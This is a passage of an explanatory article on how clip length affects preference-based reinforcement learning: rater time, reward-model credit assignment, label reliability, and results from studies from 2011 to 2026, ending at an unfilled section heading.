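# Clip length in preference-based reinforcement learning

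## How do comparisons of clips train an agent?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program from people's choices between two examples of its behaviour. It grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a programmer writes the formula for the reward in advance. Writing that formula is often the hard part. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward once its camera registers no dirt, so it could earn as much reward by covering the dirt as by removing it. People who could not write a better formula can usually still watch two recordings of the robot and say which they prefer. The preference-based approach collects these answers, fits a reward function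 to them, and trains the agent on that function.

The recordings are often clips of a second or two, cut from a much longer run. Clip length affects nearly every part of the procedure.

### The agent and its task

In the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a standard test task, a simulated robot has to learn to walk. The robot has a torso on two legs and can move only forwards, backwards, up and down. At each time step of 0.008 seconds, the agent receives the *state*, which is the information it uses to choose what to do. In Walker2D, the state is 17 numbers for the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the joints, and the speeds at which all of these are changing. The agent responds with an *action*, six numbers that set the torque at the hips, knees and ankles. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and training means changing the policy.

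One complete run is an *episode*. In Walker2D, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, but ends early if the robot falls, which means its torso drops below 0.8 metres or tips by more than one radian (about 57 degrees). The sequence of states and actions recorded during an episode is a *trajectory*.

Each step also has a *reward*, a number for how good that step was. Walker2D's built-in formula gives 1 for every step the robot stays upright, adds its forward speed in metres per second, and subtracts a small penalty for large torques. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Without the torque penalty, a robot that stands still for the full eight seconds has a return of 1,000, and one that walks at a metre per second has a return of 2,000. A robot that lurches forward at two metres per second and falls after 200 steps has a return of only 600, even though the reward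 for each of its steps is three times the reward for a step of standing still.

Many training algorithms shrink later rewards by a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates state, action and reward with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The state is the picture on the screen, or a few successive pictures to capture motion. The action is a move of the player's figure, and the reward is the points scored.

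### The training loop

In the preference-based version, the agent never receives the built-in reward. Researchers either have no formula for that reward or withhold it to check the result. The training loop now in general use follows *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). It starts with the agent acting under a random policy, so the walker twitches and collapses, and the computer stores the trajectories.

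A program then cuts clips out of the trajectories. A *clip* is a contiguous piece of a trajectory, which papers also call a segment, fragment or snippet. The *clip length* is its number of steps, or its duration in seconds when someone watches it as video. In Walker2D, a clip of 125 steps lasts one second, an eighth of a full episode. The two clips in a pair normally have the same length. The program can pair clips at random, but Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and chose the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation to asking the most useful question, and in some tasks it did worse than random choice.

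A *rater* watches both clips and picks the better one. The rater may also call them equally good, which counts as half a vote for each, or give up on the comparison, which removes the pair from the data. Each recorded answer is a *label*. Many experiments replace the human rater with a *simulated rater*, a program that adds up the true rewards in each clip and picks the clip with the higher sum. This makes it easy to repeat an experiment at many settings, including different clip lengths. However, a result about clip length that rests on simulated raters alone doesn't account for any trouble a person might have in making sense of what is on the screen.

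The next step is to fit a *reward model*, usually a neural network. It predicts the reward for a single step from that step's state and action. Fitting adjusts the network until the predicted rewards, summed over each clip, agree as well as possible with the labels.

Finally, the agent trains on the predicted rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, as if the environment had supplied them. The improved policy produces new trajectories, the program cuts new clips from these, and the loop repeats, with all its parts running at the same time. Repeating the loop matters because a reward model fitted only to a beginner's clips has no data on competent behaviour, and its predictions there can be badly wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training on the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so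 it played endless rallies.

### From two sums to a probability

A label records only which clip won. To get numbers out of it, researchers need a *preference model*: an assumed formula for the probability that a rater prefers the first clip to the second. The standard formula depends on the *partial return* of each clip, the sum of the rewards over that clip and nothing else. With R1 and R2 for the two partial returns, it reads:

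P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R1 − R2)))

If the two clips' rewards have equal sums, each clip has a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. Suppose the reward model assigns rewards of 1, 0 and 1 to the steps of one clip and 0, 0 and 1 to the steps of another. The sums, 2 and 1, differ by 1, so the formula gives the first clip a probability of 0.73. A difference of 2 would give 0.88, and a difference of 5 would give more than 0.99.

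Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the idea in 1952 as a way to get scores from paired comparisons. The Elo rating in chess is closely related. It uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win, much as the gap between two clips' partial returns is used to predict which clip a person will prefer. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that nearly all recent work relies on the partial-return version, but they argue that people judge a clip by more than the sum of its rewards.

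The formula also applies no discount within the clip, which assumes that raters do not care whether a good step comes early or late. It implies that raters almost never err when the gap is large, but people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random. This lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71 and caps the probability at 0.95, however large the gap.

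To fit the reward model, researchers minimise the *cross-entropy loss*, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the answer that the rater actually gave. For a single label it is:

loss = −[μ₁ ln P + μ₂ ln(1 − P)]

Here P is the predicted probability that the rater chooses clip 1. The pair (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the rater chose clip 1, (0, 1) if the rater chose clip 2, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The total loss is the sum over all labels. In the example, using the plain formula, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the first clip and 1.31 if the rater picks the second. Fitting pushes the partial returns apart in the first case and together in the second, in proportion to the gap between the label and the prediction. The gap is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the less expected choice leads to a larger correction.

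The loss depends only on the sum of the predicted rewards in each clip. It therefore pushes the predicted reward up equally for every step in the winning clip and down equally for every step in the losing clip, regardless of what happened at each step. For a three-step clip, predicted rewards of (1, 0, 1), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2) all give the same loss because each sums to 2.

Raters compare clips, and the reward model infers a reward for each step from their labels. The agent then trains on the sum of those rewards over a whole episode. Raters don't label single steps, and they usually don't label whole episodes either, so the agent maximises a quantity that no rater has directly judged. If clips last 125 steps and an episode lasts 1,000, the labels constrain sums of 125 predicted rewards, but the loss has no term for the sum of all 1,000.

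Working out which steps led to the rater's judgment is the problem of *credit assignment*. A single label is not enough to solve it, but many labels together can solve much of it, because the same kinds of step appear in different combinations. If the walker stumbles in one clip but not in an otherwise similar one, the label is mostly evidence about the stumble. Over hundreds of comparisons, the network learns to predict low rewards for steps that appear repeatedly in losing clips. Because it makes similar predictions for similar states, it also predicts low rewards for stumbles that no rater saw.

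Wirth and colleagues treat credit assignment as the downside of making the rater's job easier. If raters compared two actions in the same state, the algorithm would have little credit to assign, but the raters would have to know how each action turns out in the long run. Comparing trajectories lets raters see at least some of the consequences, but the algorithm must then work out which steps were responsible for them. Wirth and colleagues also note in their survey that a comparison of two actions is formally a comparison of two trajectories with a single element each. Clip length can therefore range from a single step, which leaves no credit to divide but shows the rater almost nothing, to the full episode, which shows the rater everything but requires the algorithm to spread one judgment over, in the walker's case, a thousand steps.

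### Whole trajectories, then short ones

Early work used long clips. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarm robotics. An expert wants a certain behaviour from the swarm as a whole, so it is hard to write a reward for the individual robot, and no human can demonstrate how one robot in a swarm should act. Instead, the robot demonstrated a policy for a full run, which lasted 2,000 steps in a maze task. The expert ranked the demonstration against earlier ones, the algorithm updated an estimate of the return, and the robot used that estimate to search for the next policy to demonstrate.

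To form its estimate, the algorithm grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, described each trajectory by the share of time spent in each cluster, and gave every cluster a weight. The expert ranked whole runs, but the fitted weights put a value on individual moments, much as a reward model does now. In the maze, the robot reached its goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's rankings without the learned estimate.

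A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) cut the number of questions further by choosing each new demonstration for its expected usefulness and comparing it only with the best one so far. About 15 comparisons were enough to match a rival method that learned from an expert's own demonstration. One test was the mountain car, an underpowered vehicle that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, with trajectories of up to 1,000 steps. The other was a simulated cancer treatment, in which the preferred course was the one with the lowest sum of tumour size and drug toxicity at the end of twelve months, so the comparison depended only on the last month. In both papers, a program simulated the expert. Both papers end by suggesting that an expert may like or dislike a fragment of a trajectory rather than the whole.

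Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli introduced short trajectories in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They placed a simulated agent in a chosen state, ran two candidate policies from there for a fixed number of steps, and asked which run was better. Three of their four tasks used runs of only 10 or 20 steps. The fourth, balancing a bicycle, used runs of 300 steps, a few seconds of riding in that simulator, though the full task lasts 30,000 steps. They kept the runs short because their method, unlike the 2011 one, did not need trajectories long enough to give a fair picture of where a policy spends its time, and because they thought pairs of short demonstrations would be "intuitive and manageable" for an expert.

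That second reason is plausible, but Wilson and colleagues' experiments could not test it, because no human answered the questions. An automated expert compared each run with what a hand-designed target policy would have done from the same state and favoured the closer run, with some noise. Wilson and colleagues also inferred the target policy directly from the answers instead of fitting a reward, so they did not face the problem of adding up step rewards over an episode.

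Wilson and colleagues started their runs close to balance because from most positions the bicycle is already in an uncontrollable spiral, and two short runs from such a position look nearly the same whatever the policies do. A shared starting state also helps because, as Wirth and colleagues point out, a preference between trajectories that begin in different situations may reflect the situation and not the behaviour. They wrote that they knew of no algorithm able to deal with such pairs. But a shared start requires a simulator that can put the agent into any state on demand. Christiano and colleagues avoided this requirement by cutting clips from wherever the agent happened to be. They showed the clips to human raters and reported that the method still worked.

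## Why are raters shown short clips instead of whole episodes?

Short clips save human time. Agents often need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience to learn a task, and nobody can watch and score all of it. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude before training such agents became practical, so they showed people only a small sample of the agent's behaviour, in clips of one to two seconds.

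OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from a rater's comparisons between about 900 pairs of clips. The robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, but the rater worked for less than an hour. At 1.5 seconds per clip, 900 pairs add up to 45 minutes of footage, roughly one per cent of the 70 hours.

### The 2017 design

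For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips containing 15 to 60 steps, depending on the task. For Atari games, they used 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. Steps do not convert to seconds at a fixed rate, so a clip's length in steps is not enough to work out how long the rater had to look at it. Sixty steps in 1.5 seconds is 40 steps per second of video, while the standard Walker2D simulates 125 steps per second.

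Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They averaged three to five seconds per answer. Each robot task used 700 human labels, which at that speed is 35 to 58 minutes of work. Each Atari game used 5,500 labels, and the longest experiments took about five hours of human time, so the Atari raters must have averaged close to three seconds per answer.

That was enough for the robots to perform nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as useful as a simulated rater's labels to equally useful, depending on the task. The Atari results were more mixed. Agents learned a good deal in most games, but with human labels they never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

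The instructions helped raters answer quickly. The robot version read, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Atari raters had to ignore how the agent got into its situation, including how many lives it had left and which level it had reached. They could answer with the arrow keys. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to hold its tip near a target, the instructions also explained how to judge clips with both good and bad moments. An arm that was near the target for a while and far from it for a while counted as worse than one that stayed at a medium distance.

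Short clips also required preparation time that the three to five seconds per label do not include. Each contractor had to play an Atari game for five minutes before labelling it, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. Those five minutes add almost nothing per label when spread over thousands of labels, but they would add six seconds per label for someone who answers only 50 questions.

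### What the study found about length

In one experiment on the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues cut the clips down to a single step. They left out Atari because their reward model for it needs several successive frames as input. A simulated rater supplied 700 labels per run, and they averaged five runs. They concluded that matching their earlier results with single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons. A still image cannot confuse a simulated rater, so the extra comparisons must be needed because the reward model learns little from each pair of single steps.

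Very short clips can also produce too many ties. In many Atari games most steps earn no points, so two single steps would usually both score zero and the simulated rater would call them equal. Clips of 25 steps contain more events, and ties never made up a large majority of the Atari data.

Christiano and colleagues tested clips of different lengths and concluded that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. For example, the reward model learns more from a three-second clip than from a one-second clip, but less than three times as much.

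Christiano and colleagues also reported that raters needed a while just to understand the situation in short clips, while for longer clips the time they took grew roughly in line with clip length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length at which this linear growth held. In the conference version of the paper, they instead wrote that cutting clips to less than one or two seconds in early experiments did not significantly reduce the time per label, so shorter clips seemed less useful per second of a rater's time.

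Both versions describe a minimum time per answer, however short the clip is. Neither includes a table of clip lengths and response times, or reports how many raters were timed, which lengths they saw, or how much the times varied between tasks. The remarks are plausible and useful as a report from people who had collected tens of thousands of labels, but they are not a measurement that another researcher could apply to a different task.

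### Working the cost through

A simple model shows why a minimum time matters. In it, each answer takes a fixed time *c*, for the rater to work out what is on the screen, decide and press a key, plus the time *L* that the clips take to play. The two clips play side by side, as Zhang and colleagues describe, so a pair of 1.5-second clips takes 1.5 seconds to watch once. If *c* is 2.5 seconds, an answer takes four seconds, the middle of the range in the 2017 study. The numbers below are illustrative, and only the 1.5-second row has any supporting data.

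| Clip length | Time per label | Labels per hour | Minutes of each hour spent watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.6 s | 1,385 | 2 |
| 0.5 s | 3.0 s | 1,200 | 10 |
| 1.5 s | 4.0 s | 900 | 23 |
| 3 s | 5.5 s | 655 | 33 |
| 8 s | 10.5 s | 343 | 46 |
| 25 s | 27.5 s | 131 | 55 |

Shorter clips always give more labels per hour, but the gains shrink. Cutting clips from eight seconds to 1.5 seconds multiplies the number of labels by 2.6. Cutting them further, to a tenth of a second, multiplies it by only 1.5, and each label then covers a fifteenth as much behaviour. With clips that short, the rater spends 58 minutes of every hour getting oriented and answering.

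To find the best length, the model also needs the value of a label. Suppose that this grows as *L* to the power *p*. If longer clips are more helpful per clip, *p* is above 0. If they are less helpful per frame, *p* is below 1. The value collected per hour is then proportional to *Lᵖ* / (*c* + *L*), which is highest when

*L* = *c* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

When *p* is one half, the best clip length equals the fixed time, 2.5 seconds. It falls to 1.25 seconds when *p* is one third and rises to 22.5 seconds when *p* is 0.9. Nobody has measured *p* for the 2017 tasks, so we cannot use the formula to confirm that 1.5 seconds was the right choice. But the two findings about helpfulness, together with any fixed time at all, imply that the best clip is longer than a single frame and shorter than the longest possible clip.

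The best length also rises in proportion to the fixed time, so if a scene takes twice as long to understand, the clip should be twice as long. The fixed time probably varies a lot. One way to reduce it is to give both clips in a pair the same start, goal and obstacles, as in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so that the rater has only one scene to take in. Practice also helps. *FARPLS* (2024), which tested a labelling system for recordings of robots, found that the average time per pair fell as participants got used to the task. Under the model, experienced raters should therefore see shorter clips than beginners.

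Raters don't spend all their time labelling clips. In *RIME* (2024), raters labelled clips of a hopping robot in batches, between rounds of training. Each person spent about five minutes labelling, but the whole job took about 20, partly because they had to wait for the programs. Halving the clip length would have saved at most two or three minutes.

### The price of whole trajectories

The earlier experiments by Akrour and colleagues compared whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues estimated how much human time short clips save by comparison, and they worded the estimate differently in the two versions of their 2017 paper. In one, they wrote that they had gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues in less than ten times as much human time, which means that each comparison took less than a tenth as long. In the other, they wrote that whole trajectories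 take about ten times as much human time per data point, which roughly agrees. But neither estimate is a measurement, because Akrour and colleagues' 2011 and 2012 experiments used a simulated expert and so involved no human time to compare with.

In the model above, labeling a 37.5-second clip takes 40 seconds, ten times as long as labeling a 1.5-second clip. Whether a whole episode is that long depends on the task. A 1,000-step Walker2D episode lasts eight seconds at normal speed and would take only 2.6 times as long to label as a 1.5-second clip. Played at 40 steps per second, it would last 25 seconds and take about seven times as long to label. A ten-minute game would take 150 times as long, and a rater would get through six comparisons an hour. Short clips therefore save a great deal of time for long games and fairly little for short robot tasks.

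Christiano and colleagues needed about five hours of human time to collect 5,000 labels, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for one Atari training run cost about $25. Because the two costs were similar, they saw little to gain from cutting the number of labels further. If each label had taken ten times as long, the same 5,000 labels would have cost about $360 and made up most of the budget.

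That comparison is a little unfair to whole episodes, because a project that used them might not need 5,000 labels. At ten times the price per label, it would break even with a tenth as many. Akrour and colleagues needed only about 15 comparisons in 2012, but their tasks had at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) or a small number of discrete states, and they described behaviour to the algorithm with hand-designed features. The robots in the 2017 study had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the reward model had to learn what mattered. The 2017 study did not test whole episodes on the same tasks, so it doesn't show how many labels they would have saved.

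### Clip lengths since 2017

Later work has mostly stayed with clips of a few dozen steps. *S-EPOA* (2024) picks pairs of clips that raters can easily tell apart. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) combines comparisons of clips with recordings of good and bad performances. *PAWS* (2026) trains a policy on scores for whole clips, mainly in tasks where a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects.

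| Work | Clip length in steps | Seconds on screen | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | 15–60 | 1.5 | People and simulated raters |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 25 | 1.7 | People and simulated raters |
| *S-EPOA* | 50 | 1.5 | Mostly simulated raters; the researchers themselves in some tests |
| Brown and colleagues | 32, or 16 in a grid world | No human viewers | Simulated raters |
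| *PAWS* | 64 | Not stated | Mostly simulated raters; ten people in one test |

These clips vary more in the share of an episode they cover than in length. Brown and colleagues used 32-step clips both for a running robot with 1,000-step episodes, where a clip covers about 3 per cent of the episode, and for a lunar lander with 250-step episodes, where it covers about 13 per cent. The walking and running tasks in *PAWS* also have 250-step episodes, so a 64-step clip would cover about a quarter of an episode.

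Few of these numbers come with a reason. *S-EPOA* uses 50 steps both for its own method and for PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm it compares against, whose original settings it keeps. Several other methods in the same comparison also take most of their settings from PEBBLE. Brown and colleagues list their clip lengths of 16 and 32 in a table of settings, next to the episode length, without explaining either. *PAWS* follows an earlier method, CPL, in much of its experimental setup, but it does say that it avoids one-step clips because they give too little context for anyone to judge the behaviour.

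Researchers comparing two algorithms have good reason to keep the clip length from earlier papers, because they should change only the algorithm. But a length reused across several papers can look better supported than it is. The original argument for short clips was also about human time, and most of these experiments use simulated raters, which answer instantly however long the clip is. The common use of 50-step clips is therefore very little evidence that this length suits people.

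SURF, one of the methods that *S-EPOA* tests, randomly crops 60-step clips to between 45 and 55 steps, which gives the reward model more training examples without asking raters more questions. This works only if the rater's answer for the full clip would still be right for the cropped one. That assumption is reasonable for a robot running at a steady pace, but riskier if the deciding event, such as a fall, happens in the last ten steps and may be cropped out.

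Zhang and colleagues called the choice of length "challenging" in 2021 because shorter clips let people give more detailed feedback but interrupt them more often. They also warned that even a small number of labels can still take a lot of work, since watching and comparing two recordings takes time and mental effort. They suggested that raters could adjust the length themselves during training, or that the agent could change it according to how detailed the feedback needs to be. The 2024 to 2026 experiments in the table did neither. In the *PAWS* test with human raters, people could play, pause and stop the videos but could not change the length of the clips.

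*SP3O* (2026) is unusual in deriving a best length. It starts from a fixed number of steps that a rater can watch between two updates of the policy. With a limit of 6,000 steps, for example, a rater could compare 3,000 pairs of single steps, 60 pairs of 50-step clips, or six pairs of 500-step clips. *SP3O* assumes that raters judge a clip partly by how well they expect things to go after it ends, and that these expectations are partly wrong. Comparing more pairs of one-step clips doesn't reduce the resulting error. Longer clips do reduce it, because whatever follows them is further in the future and is discounted more. But longer clips also leave fewer pairs to average over, which adds noise, so the best length balances this noise against the error from raters' expectations.

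This analysis counts the steps a rater watches but not the time it takes to start each new comparison. Sixty pairs of 50-step clips contain as much footage as six pairs of 500-step clips, but they are more work for a human rater, who has to get oriented and answer 54 more times. Including the fixed time per comparison would make the best clip length longer than the one *SP3O* derives.

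## Are labels on short clips more reliable?

Many papers assume that people find short clips easier to judge. *SP3O*, for example, gives ease of evaluation as one reason to compare segments instead of whole trajectories. The claim is plausible, but a limited literature search found no controlled study of how clip length affects human raters' accuracy or their agreement with one another.

Such a study would not take much work. A researcher could cut the same trajectories into clips of several lengths, assign them to raters at random, and check the answers against a known reward. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent would take roughly 900 independent labels at each length. Contractors working at the speed of those in the 2017 study could provide 900 labels for 1.5-second clips in about an hour.

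The closest evidence comes from *RoboGaze* (2026), in which annotators marked failures in 914 robot videos, with two independent passes over each video. Agreement on whether a video contained a failure fell steadily with length, from a kappa of 0.77 for videos of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 for videos of more than 80 seconds (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). This fits the idea that long recordings are harder to judge, but the longer videos may have shown harder tasks. The annotators were also looking for failures rather than choosing between two videos, and even 15 seconds is ten times as long as a typical clip.

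Some researchers have found short clips hard to judge. In a study where people rated clips one at a time, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) allowed clips of up to 200 steps because 50-step clips were "too short to adequately assess behavior". Christiano and colleagues found that longer Atari clips were often easier to compare than single frames because they gave more context. Both observations come from experience rather than measurement.

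A label can be wrong for at least three reasons. The two clips may be too similar to tell apart. The rater may miss something, or forget it before answering. Or the rater may see everything but judge it by a different standard from the one built into the reward model. There is no reason to expect clip length to affect all three in the same way.

### Clips that look alike

The standard preference model implies that longer clips give more reliable labels. Suppose one Walker2D robot moves at 1.0 metres per second and another at 1.1, and they are otherwise identical, so their rewards differ by 0.1 at every step. The model gives the faster robot a 52 per cent chance of being preferred on a single step, 73 per cent on a 10-step clip and 99 per cent on a 50-step clip.

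People are unlikely to label clips as accurately as the formula predicts. Fifty steps of Walker2D last 0.4 seconds, and in that time the faster robot gets only four centimetres further ahead. A longer clip would probably help, since the gap keeps growing, but the formula's near-certainty comes from adding up rewards and isn't based on evidence about what people can see.

A simulated rater in *RIME* assumes instead that the threshold for telling two clips apart grows in proportion to their length. It treats two clips as equal if their partial returns differ by less than a tenth of the current policy's average return over the same number of steps. If the average reward is 2 per step, the two walkers count as equal at any length, because their gap of 0.1 per step is always below the threshold of 0.2 per step. Longer clips can even produce more ties, because when each clip has good and bad moments,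 the differences partly cancel while the threshold keeps rising. Only human labels at several clip lengths could show which assumption is more accurate.

*S-EPOA* measured how the reward gap between two clips affects the accuracy of human labels, but only at one clip length. The researchers themselves watched pairs of 50-step clips, each 1.5 seconds long, and chose the one that did better at the task. Their written instructions for the running cheetah robot were to prefer the faster one or, if the speeds were similar, the one that had travelled further. They labelled 60 pairs at each level of reward difference, and their choices matched the true reward less often when the difference was smaller.

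Sixty labels are enough to show a clear trend but too few to estimate an error rate precisely. A match rate of 80 per cent, for example, would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The raters also knew the tasks well, so people unfamiliar with them might make more mistakes.

Many methods choose the pairs on which several reward models disagree most, which makes the problem worse. *S-EPOA* proves that, under simplifying assumptions, disagreement rises as the true returns of two clips get closer, so this rule tends to pick pairs that people cannot tell apart. In four simulated tasks, a noisy simulated rater could distinguish only 24 to 36 per cent of the pairs chosen by disagreement, compared with 29 to 48 per cent of those chosen by the paper's new method, which favours clips of clearly different skills. These percentages cannot be used to judge the effect of clip length,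 because the rater's threshold applied to the returns of the whole trajectories from which the clips came. Two trajectories with equal returns can still yield very different clips, for instance if only one clip includes a fall.

Language models have the same trouble when they replace human raters. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, pairs of 10-step clips of a robot arm whose task was to press a button. The clips were written out as coordinates. In one pair, the first arm drifted upwards and the second moved a little to the left and back, and neither came close to the button. A person could compare these clips by distance or smoothness, but it is hard to say which is the better attempt at pressing the button. Tu and colleagues call this "query ambiguity".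 The model's answers matched those of a simulated rater only 58.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

They then asked about each pair twice, with the order of the clips swapped, and discarded the pair if the answer changed. Accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to 64.8 per cent. In the full method, the language model also wrote imagined, better trajectories for the reward model to learn from, and accuracy reached 72.3 per cent. It rose because the agent had improved, which made its clips more varied and easier to rank, although the language model was no better at judging and the clips were still 10 steps long. Even then, the swap test removed 34 to 38 per cent of the pairs, depending on the task. Longer clips would have given each arm more time to move towards or away from the button, which might have made some of these pairs easier to rank, but the experiments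 did not test that.

### What raters miss or forget

A longer clip gives the rater more to watch and remember. *FARPLS* reports interviews with 12 people who had just compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can from one table to another. Some struggled to decide what mattered. One thought at first that the arm must never knock the can over, then changed his mind when he saw it pick up a fallen can. Others could not say whether a path was long because they did not know what a normal path looked like. People also overlooked details, and one did not notice the can bumping the table. Several were bored or tired.

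The researchers then built an interface to deal with these problems. It showed pairs of clearly different clips first, had buttons that jumped to key moments such as collisions, marked unusual features on a chart, and gave feedback on progress. They compared it with a plain two-video interface in a test with 42 people. Each person labelled 105 different pairs and saw 10 of them again without being told.

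People gave the same answer to a repeated pair 79 per cent of the time with the plain interface and 89 per cent of the time with the new one. If every pair had a right answer and raters made mistakes at random, at the same rate on every pair, these figures would mean that about 12 per cent of answers were wrong with the plain interface and 6 per cent with the new one. But a repeat test cannot detect a mistake that a rater makes both times, such as overlooking the same collision.

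Raters had little idea how reliable they were. The two groups did not differ significantly in their confidence, or in how much they thought they had overlooked. Researchers therefore cannot find out which clip length gives more reliable labels by asking people which length they feel sure about. The group with the new interface also spent 39 per cent longer on the labels, so part of the gain may have come from the extra time rather than the interface's features.

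The videos showed whole runs of up to eight seconds, and the researchers did not vary the length. A 1.5-second clip would contain fewer details to overlook. But it is unclear whether shorter clips would help people form criteria, and they might make fatigue worse because raters would make far more decisions per hour. It is unknown whether people tire from watching the footage or from making the decisions.

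In *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary comparison is inefficient because a person has to remember two trajectories to produce a single label. Their method, SeqRank, reuses one clip from the previous question, so only the other is new. The reused clip is either the most recent one or the best one so far.

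Hwang and colleagues asked participants to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, with higher scores also meaning less stress. Ordinary pairs scored 2.20, pairs that carried over the latest clip scored 3.00, and pairs that carried over the best clip scored 3.93. Participants preferred pairs with a familiar clip, but the researchers did not test what anyone remembered. If memory is the reason, the advantage should be small for 1.5-second clips played side by side and larger for one-minute clips.

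With SeqRank, one wrong answer can also put several wrong labels into the data. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, the program adds a label ranking A above C without asking the rater. When the best clip so far carries over to the next comparison, each answer yields almost two labels on average.

### Raters with a different standard

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared a crowd of 2,033 people with a simulated rater. Fifty people judged each pair of clips of a simulated walker, and the majority answer became the label. They could also call the clips equal or answer "cannot tell", and pairs with a "cannot tell" majority were removed. The paper doesn't give the clip length, but its settings follow earlier work with PEBBLE, for which *S-EPOA* lists 50 steps, so the clips were probably 50 steps long.

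In the first of ten labelling rounds, the crowd labelled the same 200 pairs for three tasks, choosing the better example of standing, walking or running. In the table below, an agent's score is its return as a share of that of an agent trained on the true reward for the same number of steps.

| Task | First-round crowd labels that matched the simulated rater | Score after the first round: crowd / simulated | Score after the last round: crowd / simulated |
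|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

The crowd's labels matched the simulated rater's 58 to 75 per cent of the time, although the clips, and therefore their length, were identical. So reliability depends heavily on the question asked. The match rate also understates how good the crowd was, because the simulated rater never called a tie, so the labels could not match whenever the crowd did.

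Agents trained on crowd labels did better at first, even though the raters barely agreed (kappa was about 0.1). Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties helped. Early clips show a robot flailing almost at random, and a tie is a sensible answer when neither clip looks like walking. By the last round, kappa had risen to 0.45, but the agents trained on crowd labels had fallen behind. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target.

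Results on the standing task suggest another possible explanation, that raters shared a standard that differed from the built-in reward. Across all the rounds, the crowd matched the simulated rater less often on standing than on the other two tasks, and its agent ended up furthest behind. If random slips were the main problem, the raters should have disagreed among themselves, but in the later rounds they agreed on most standing pairs. A shared blind spot, such as failing to notice a slight tilt, would produce the same pattern. The built-in reward also supplied the final scores, so an agent that people liked better could still have scored lower.

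Labels that raters agree on are not always more useful for training. When Metcalf and colleagues trained only on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, the score for walking was 0.56, compared with 0.87 for a random 100. For standing, it was 0.55 compared with 0.66. Only running improved, and only slightly. Finding that raters agree more on short clips would therefore not be enough to show that short clips produce better agents.

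Raters in other studies have also disagreed with the reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the true partial return printed above each one as a tie-breaker. In one kind of comparison, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower number, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. Showing raters more of the behaviour does not necessarily remove the disagreement. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), people rated videos of episodes rather than short excerpts. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, the built-in reward was given for moving forwards while upright, but raters did not regard the resulting movement as walking or crawling.

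Raters can also improve training by judging clips by a standard other than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues asked raters of a simulated four-legged robot called Ant to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and it learned significantly better from their labels than from simulated ones. In the driving game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, which helped the agent learn to pass, something it rarely did by chance. If labels were checked against a simulated rater, both kinds would count as errors whenever they contradicted the true reward.

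Very short clips may widen the gap between standards, because raters have to guess more about what happens next. In *SP3O*'s model of raters, with a discount factor of 0.99, an error in that guess keeps 61 per cent of its weight after a 50-step clip and 14 per cent after a 200-step clip. These weights follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has estimated them from people's answers.

### Allowing for wrong labels

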